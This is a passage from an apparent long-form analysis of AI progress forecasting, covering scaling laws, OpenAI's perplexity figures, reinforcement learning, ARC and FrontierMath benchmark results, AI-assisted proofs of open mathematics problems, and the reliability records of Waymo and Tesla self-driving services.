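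The formula can also be too pessimistic, because in much real work a model can notice a mistake and fix it. Sinha and colleagues counted any error as failure. Their finding that bigger models lasted longer before failing, with no sign of diminishing returns, is based on at most four sizes from each family of models. Their task of adding numbers from a dictionary is much simpler than most jobs, although they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website.

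### A forecast based on training budgets

In *Scaling AI* (December 2023), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a scaling law to estimate how much models would improve with bigger training budgets. OpenAI had published a power law for its models' success at writing short programs, but in units that few people outside the field would understand. Lohn converted it into dollars and success rates, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train.

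| Training budget | Programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | 91% |

Increasing the budget 10,000-fold, from $100 million to $1 trillion, would add 17 percentage points. The returns look better when measured by the share of remaining failures removed, which is roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase, but the gains are still very expensive.

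The record on this benchmark was already 94.4% when Lohn wrote. Its holder had achieved it by adapting GPT-4 to programming, not by training a bigger model. Lohn pointed this out himself and concluded that ingenuity could outperform investment. He also warned that small improvements might unlock valuable abilities.

He was less accurate about where the industry was going. He saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger models. The gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said it was not training a GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in 2025 and was a big improvement on GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 could complete software tasks about 25 times as long as GPT-4 could, compared with a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In roughly the first ten months of 2025, leading systems' scores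 rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields. Transformer reported that such gains had come largely without larger training runs.

The curve Lohn extended described one method with a growing budget. It may have estimated that method's cost well, but it was a poor guide to what models would soon be able to do, because developers found other ways to improve them.

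### Adding new inputs as old ones flatten

The most important of those other ways was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It produced reasoning models, which can use more compute on a hard question than on an easy one by writing a longer chain of thought.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss does not measure this kind of progress.

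Each new input can have diminishing returns of its own. Developers can use more compute at answer time by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies in parallel, but the two don't work equally well. In Sinha's tests, longer reasoning greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete, while taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only slightly. In his October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that more agents working in parallel mostly finish solvable problems sooner, and that their advantage on harder problems fades quickly. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, noted that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. So the gains can be large when the problem suits the method, and Naam acknowledges that the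 experimental data are thin.

A series of flattening curves can add up to steady progress, as with successive generations of chess programs. Suppose researchers introduce one new method a year, and each adds 8 points of capability in its first year and half as much each year after. The combined gains in the first five years are then 8, 12, 14, 15 and 15.5 points. Each method adds less every year, yet overall progress speeds up and then levels off just below 16 points a year. If no new method arrives in year six, the gain drops to 7.75 points, and a forecaster could not have predicted that drop from the first five years' totals.

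People disagree about whether to expect more such methods. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and believes the field has returned to an age of research, only with bigger computers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. The two views are compatible if scaling includes finding new things to scale.

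### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with figures that help to separate pretraining from everything that comes after it. The essay gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining and before later training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test material as a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Code is much more predictable than prose, which is one reason the losses are far below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for ordinary text.

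The third column below converts each value into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
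| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Most of the improvement between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 came after GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi found little difference in loss on the published graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The loss then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss still. Capability grew quickly from 2023 to late 2025 while the loss barely moved, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from reinforcement learning and other later stages.

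That flat stretch is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped improving models. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* indicates that OpenAI went several releases without training a new base model from scratch. GPT-4.5, which was larger, did have a lower loss. As with the factoring record, the pause may have come more from where people put their effort than from a limit. OpenAI attributes the rapid improvement of 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

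The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph might not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the graph's shape came from how the data was measured, which thezvi thinks is unlikely but possible. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same material with the same tokens and reported 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That allows a fair comparison between the two companies' models, but it does not settle how to compare OpenAI's older models with its newer ones.

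Nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, for this material either, so the share of reducible loss removed is uncertain. If the floor were 0.30, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of the reducible loss. If it were 0.65, the same fall would have removed 58%. OpenAI expects the loss to improve more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. The slope of the loss curve would then be a misleading measure of progress.

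OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits to development, defined partly by perplexity, until they can better monitor more capable models. For these limits to work, perplexity has to indicate what a model can do, and so far it has done so mainly in hindsight. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results after an upgrade to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, but thezvi points out that many things improve at once, so the lower loss need not have caused the jump. Developers can use a scaling law to predict roughly what the next model's loss will be, but not what the model will be able to do.

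### Will reinforcement learning slow down too?

Many forecasters expected gains from reinforcement learning to slow once it took up a large share of training compute. Suppose a company spends 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 units to 109. A second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. If each tenfold increase adds about the same capability, the first gain requires 9% more total compute, the second nearly twice as much and the third about five and a half times as much. Progress would be very fast for a year or two, then fall back to the rate the company could sustain by increasing its total compute or improving its methods. Some expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

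The share seems to have grown quickly. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. The manager said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But these figures cover only one supplier, which has an interest in selling such work, and they don't show what share of their compute the developers themselves used for reinforcement learning.

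Overall progress had not slowed by late 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in November 2026 and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its rate changed.

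Nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may both have had the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. That would weaken a popular explanation for the second acceleration, that coding agents were speeding up Anthropic's research. It also offers a rough test of the predicted slowdown. OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning first, so its progress should have slowed first, but it had not slowed two years later.

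The test has a serious weakness. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in 2026, so better base models could have offset shrinking gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can also shift effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to push reinforcement learning harder. The prediction that overall progress would slow has therefore failed so far, but the narrower prediction about reinforcement learning is unresolved. To test it, researchers would need to repeat the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 on newer base models and know how much reinforcement learning each model received.

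## Mathematics and ARC puzzles: years near zero, then near-perfect scores

Reinforcement learning should help most where a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and a family of puzzles called ARC. Language models scored close to zero on the hardest tests of each (for four years on the first ARC puzzles) and then came close to full marks.

### The original ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to test how well a system adapts to something new rather than how much it knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second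 only the largest, recoloured red. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers help little.

People find the puzzles easy. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private test set scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. Language models solved almost none of them for years. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs that tried large numbers of possible rules could reach up to 50% years earlier, so the difficulty was specific to language models.

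In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC puzzles by sampling six answers to each, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The new method brought a very large gain, but returns to compute within it diminished steeply. Using 172 times as much compute cut the failure rate only by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside the company knew how much it helped.

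AI models have little left to gain on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with exactly the same score, 98.5%, so the missing 1.5% is probably due to a faulty or ambiguous puzzle.

### Two harder versions

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used harder puzzles, each solved by at least two members of the public in testing. Chollet had guessed that o3 might score under 30%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025, a different version from the one ARC Prize had first tested, scored below 3%.

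| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | about 3% | −3.5 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 2.1 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 3.1 |

The three gains are 35, 52 and 7 percentage points. In log-odds they are 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0, so progress was fairly steady for the first year. The later slowdown may be real, or these puzzles too may have a ceiling below 100%.

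ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it, and the score depends on how few actions this takes. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch.

Scores for later models depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. An adapted harness uses features built by the model's developer to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long.

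ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard one.

ARC Prize reports scores from both the standard harness and OpenAI's own settings, since the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use, and they are the better guide for a forecaster who wants to know what customers can do with a model. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model's 99.9%, from OpenAI's settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8%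 to 62.7%, which is still remarkable for models released eight weeks apart.

ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. On the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

Success on the older puzzles does not guarantee success on the games. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third, which uses games. A different harness might raise the last score, but probably not to 80%.

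### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched a mathematics benchmark in November 2024 because models were nearing the top scores on older ones. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described a collection of original problems written by experts. The first 300 ranged from very hard undergraduate questions (Tier 1) to problems a new research student might meet (Tier 3). Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest might remain beyond AI for several years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

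Tier 4 followed in July 2025, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The model submits a short program that returns a number or formula, and nobody has to read its reasoning. The best score at launch was about 5%. Wolf (2025) reports 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, which is three of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private, and says most leading models scored zero.

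| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | −2.7 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.8 |
| June 2026 (revised test) | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 (revised test) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The middle of this rise looks steeper than it was because Epoch AI repaired the test. An audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original version. The maximum possible score was probably higher, since some errors would not have changed the answer. Scores on the old version, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, still understated what the models could do by an unknown amount.

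OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, which raises the suspicion that it trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. The samples are small, but training on the problems should have made the first score higher, not lower.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised test, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch had once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some problems for decades.

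### From set questions to open problems

Every FrontierMath problem had an answer that its author already knew. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI noted that high-school mathematics had still been a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had.

An OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, mathematician Paul Erdős's question about points in a plane. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that in July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems, including a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. Finding all ten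 solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, OpenAI's model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American noted that this was only the second Millennium Prize Problem anyone had solved.

The third was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve it that summer. Claude could not, though it improved a related result. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than before.

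On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, thezvi reports.

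These results show that AI can solve extremely hard problems, but not how often it does, because companies mostly announce their successes (though OpenAI's Noam Brown did say that the company had tried other major problems in August and failed). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested models on a fixed list of 68 important Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

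Results were very different on easier research problems. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested AI systems in October on ten problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Astra on its own solved seven for $36, so solving two more problems raised the total cost about 50-fold. Another system, built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights that scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, solved none.

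### Why checkable tasks improved so fast

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked, so a model trained on checkable tasks can learn problem-solving methods that no person has written down.

A model learns little from a problem it almost never solves, because it has few successful attempts to learn from. In the simplest mathematical version of this training, one adjustable number sets the log-odds of success, and each round of training raises it in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so the log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly at 1%. Under these assumptions, a score would stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the developer's effort never changed. Real training is less extreme, because developers pick problems of suitable difficulty and skills carry over from easier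 problems to harder ones.

A final answer is easy to check, but a proof has to be right at every step. The Lean language lets a computer check whole proofs automatically. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a system that wrote proofs in Lean, and the system performed at silver-medal level in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The resulting paper appeared in *Nature*, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, which develops the language. Automatic checking also helps after training, because a model can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail.

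Formal proofs can take a lot of work to write, though. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove from first principles a deep result that the prose version could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail a test that requires Lean.

Longer reasoning is the third part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the group raised the amount of text a model could use per problem tenfold, because models increasingly ran into the old limit. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the test by about a third, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. (The pattern was not perfectly regular, as the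 setting with no reasoning effort scored 35.2%.)

The evidence for this explanation is strongest for the jump in 2024. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scored about 70 points higher on ARC-AGI-1, so most of that gain must have come from later training and longer reasoning. Chollet drew a similar conclusion from the history of the benchmark. Four years of scaling up GPT models had barely raised scores, and he argued that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 o3's results. He suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged which were promising, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

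The causes of the 2026 jumps are harder to separate. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the company's base models improved sharply that year. Longer written reasoning cannot be the main cause, because OpenAI says Astra needs fewer written steps than its predecessor. Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted ARC-AGI-3 harness with reasoning effort set to none.

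First Proof gives some indirect evidence that checkability matters. Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. A third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average marks for how well they explained the argument. A computer can check a proof much more easily than it can judge an explanation, so models trained on checkable tasks should show this imbalance. But many mathematicians also explain their proofs badly, so the imbalance may have other causes.

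### What a score near zero can hide

A score of zero on a short test gives little information about a model's ability. A model that could solve 6% of Tier 4-style problems would have about a 5% chance of getting none of the 48 right. So the models that scored zero in July 2025 may have been close behind the leader or far behind it.

A low score can also hide a lot of progress. If GPT-3's true success rate on ARC puzzles was one in a thousand, its log-odds of success were −6.9, compared with −2.9 for GPT-4o at 5%. That would make the gain over four years of apparent stagnation 4.0 units, about the same as the jump from GPT-4o to o3. But o3's gain took less than a year, so progress did speed up. Progress also sped up on Tier 4, where log-odds rose by 1.9 in the six months to January 2026 and by 4.5 in the next eight, though the repairs to the test account for part of the difference. In *Recent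 AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that his forecast for FrontierMath was too low partly because he had not appreciated how much a rise from 2% to 4% meant.

Repeated attempts can reveal some of the ability that a single attempt misses. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers at least once across all of Epoch AI's runs. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46%, and a single run of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 29%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the revised version of those tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Solving a problem once in many tries was an early sign that reliable success might follow.

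Scores also depend on the budget. After the official run of the Erdős test, Epoch gave Astra more attempts and more money, and it solved three more problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every solution to those three problems cost more than $300, the cheapest being $363, so the official limit would have ruled them all out. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run, and raised the total from two problems to five. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, and Epoch AI notes that they solved many of the problems on the list.

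A score of zero is not always a sign of imminent success, since a model making no progress also scores zero. A forecaster needs other evidence, such as results from repeated attempts or from easier tests of the same skill.

### Tests made from what models fail

Benchmark designers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass. Epoch created FrontierMath when older mathematics tests became too easy, and added Tier 4 when reasoning models began to catch up with the first three tiers. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet thinks human-level AI will have arrived once nobody can devise such tasks.

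Tests chosen this way will always start with low scores, however capable models have become. If a model can solve 95% of the puzzles a designer thinks of, and the designer keeps only the other 5%, the published score starts near zero. Luck makes the effect stronger. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 puzzles, it will fail about 50 of them on one run. On a test built from those 50, the same model would score about 50% on the next run without having improved.

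The Erdős test includes only problems that were open in August 2026, so it leaves out everything AI had already solved. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of similar importance and difficulty by then. If the test had included them and counted them as solved, AI's total would have been between 7% and 10%, not 3%. Excluding them makes sense because a model could have learned the published solutions, but it means the 3% doesn't measure AI's success on important Erdős problems in general.

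Selection affects the human scores as well. ARC Prize chose the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles partly because at least two people had solved each one, which guarantees that people can solve 100% of them, but not that any one person could solve them all. A test made up of puzzles that people can solve but models mostly can't will show a larger gap than a random sample of puzzles would.

ARC's defenders can fairly reply that people could solve these tasks all along. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, while two people scored 97% and 98% on the same kind of puzzle. No choice of puzzles could have produced that gap if the model had been as good as people at working out new rules. The later improvement was real too, since ARC Prize did not replace the puzzles with easier ones as scores rose. The way the puzzles were chosen only limits how far the result generalises. GPT-4o's score was good evidence that it adapted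 badly to unfamiliar puzzles, but poor evidence of how far it lagged behind people in most other work.

The reply does not apply to the hardest mathematics. Most people could not solve a single Tier 4 problem, and when AI failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, mathematicians had failed to do so for more than 160 years.

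## Self-driving cars and robots

Self-driving is the best-known example of AI taking much longer than its developers expected. Mistakes are more dangerous than in mathematics, because a car that misjudges a junction may kill someone, while a model that gets a theorem wrong can try again within seconds with almost no harm done. Progress has been slow compared with mathematics or programming, but there is little sign that it has been slowing down.

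### Promised dates and a $500 bet

In 2007 a contest called the Urban Challenge required robot cars to drive around a mock town among human drivers and each other. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by late 2010 its cars were on public roads, with a person at the wheel who took over in tricky situations.

That November the author Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. The journalist Timothy B. Lee bet him $500 that they would not. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent would win if, on her 16th birthday, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be commercially available, to buy or as a taxi, and nobody could help guide it, even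 remotely.

People closer to the technology were often more optimistic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a report that Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's project, had once hoped his son would not need a licence because driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million robotaxis for the same year. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, recalls that he too had come to believe the technology was close to large-scale use. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo's whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, about 7% of the number announced in 2018.

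Lee won the bet in March 2026, as he noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). According to the notes for an episode of *AI Summer*, Lee and Ball's podcast, he was right for the wrong reasons. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and a long tail of unusual situations did more to hold Waymo back. That judgment seems a little harsh, because his 2010 post began with the difficulty of handling every real-world situation, including fog and ice, and discussed regulators last. In a comment on the post, he wrote that driving on typical roads in normal conditions was practically a solved problem and that the hard part was managing failures.

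The wording of the bet also helped Lee. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so Avent would have won a bet on a trip across one city years before the deadline. Lee had doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s. One reader commented under the post that the route from Washington to Philadelphia might decide the result, and long freeway trips were still a problem for Waymo in 2026.

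### What was running by late 2026

Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, and now operates in 15 markets. Rides doubled roughly every six or seven months. That growth reflects how quickly Waymo deployed a system that already worked, not how quickly the driving improved. One problem with the deployment is that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

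Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its figures imply that they had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco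 and 4% above it in Austin, though it drove few miles in Austin.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of this comparison. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Empty cars could make the injury figures look better, but they don't explain the 68% well, because it includes crashes that injured nobody.

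Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) summarises the company's own report of 3.1 million driverless miles with no injuries between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. But 3.1 million miles is too few to show much about serious crashes. At the human rate that Waymo uses, 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the expected number over that distance is 0.65, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 52% chance of having none.

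The routes were also easier than average. *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (UA.News, 2026) cites the news site Electrek's finding that Tesla's driverless rides are mostly at low speeds, in limited areas and off highways. *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that the two-seat Cybercab began carrying the public in Austin in September and Dallas in November. Tesla still has to put a safety driver in the car in the San Francisco Bay Area.

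### Why handling almost every mile is not enough

Waymo's recalls in 2026 illustrate what remained difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,791 cars in the spring because its software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that it recalled 3,871 in June because they might enter freeway lanes closed for construction, which had happened at least 13 times. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem.

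The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another fault that continued after an attempted fix. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that federal investigators are examining happened after the company said the fix was in place.

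These failures are rare. At half a million rides a week, Waymo would have completed nearly three million rides in the 40 days that included the 11 freeway incidents, or about one incident per 260,000 rides. (The rate per freeway ride was higher, since many rides don't use freeways.) A customer would hardly notice an error that infrequent in a translation program. On a freeway, though, one such error could kill a road crew, and every car with the same software may make the same error in the same circumstances. Lee drew a similar contrast in 2010 between a self-driving car and a mobile phone, whose user shrugs off a dropped call and waits for reception to improve.

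Proving that a system is reliable takes a lot of driving. At 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers have one about every 4.8 million miles. A company that wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse would need about 14 million miles without such a crash, because a system that only matched human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. After a major change to the software, the company would have to decide how many of the old miles still counted.

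As a self-driving car improves, its remaining faults become harder to find. If a car fails once every 1,000 miles, a million miles of testing gives its engineers about 1,000 failures to study. If it fails once every million miles, the same testing gives them about one. The returns to each test mile therefore diminish sharply, and engineers need larger fleets, good simulations or better learning methods to keep improving the car at the same rate.

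### The Tesla series

Waymo does not publish the data needed to track its reliability on a comparable scale, but volunteers have tracked the reliability of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. A website combines surveys and data from two apps to estimate how far cars using FSD travel between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over.

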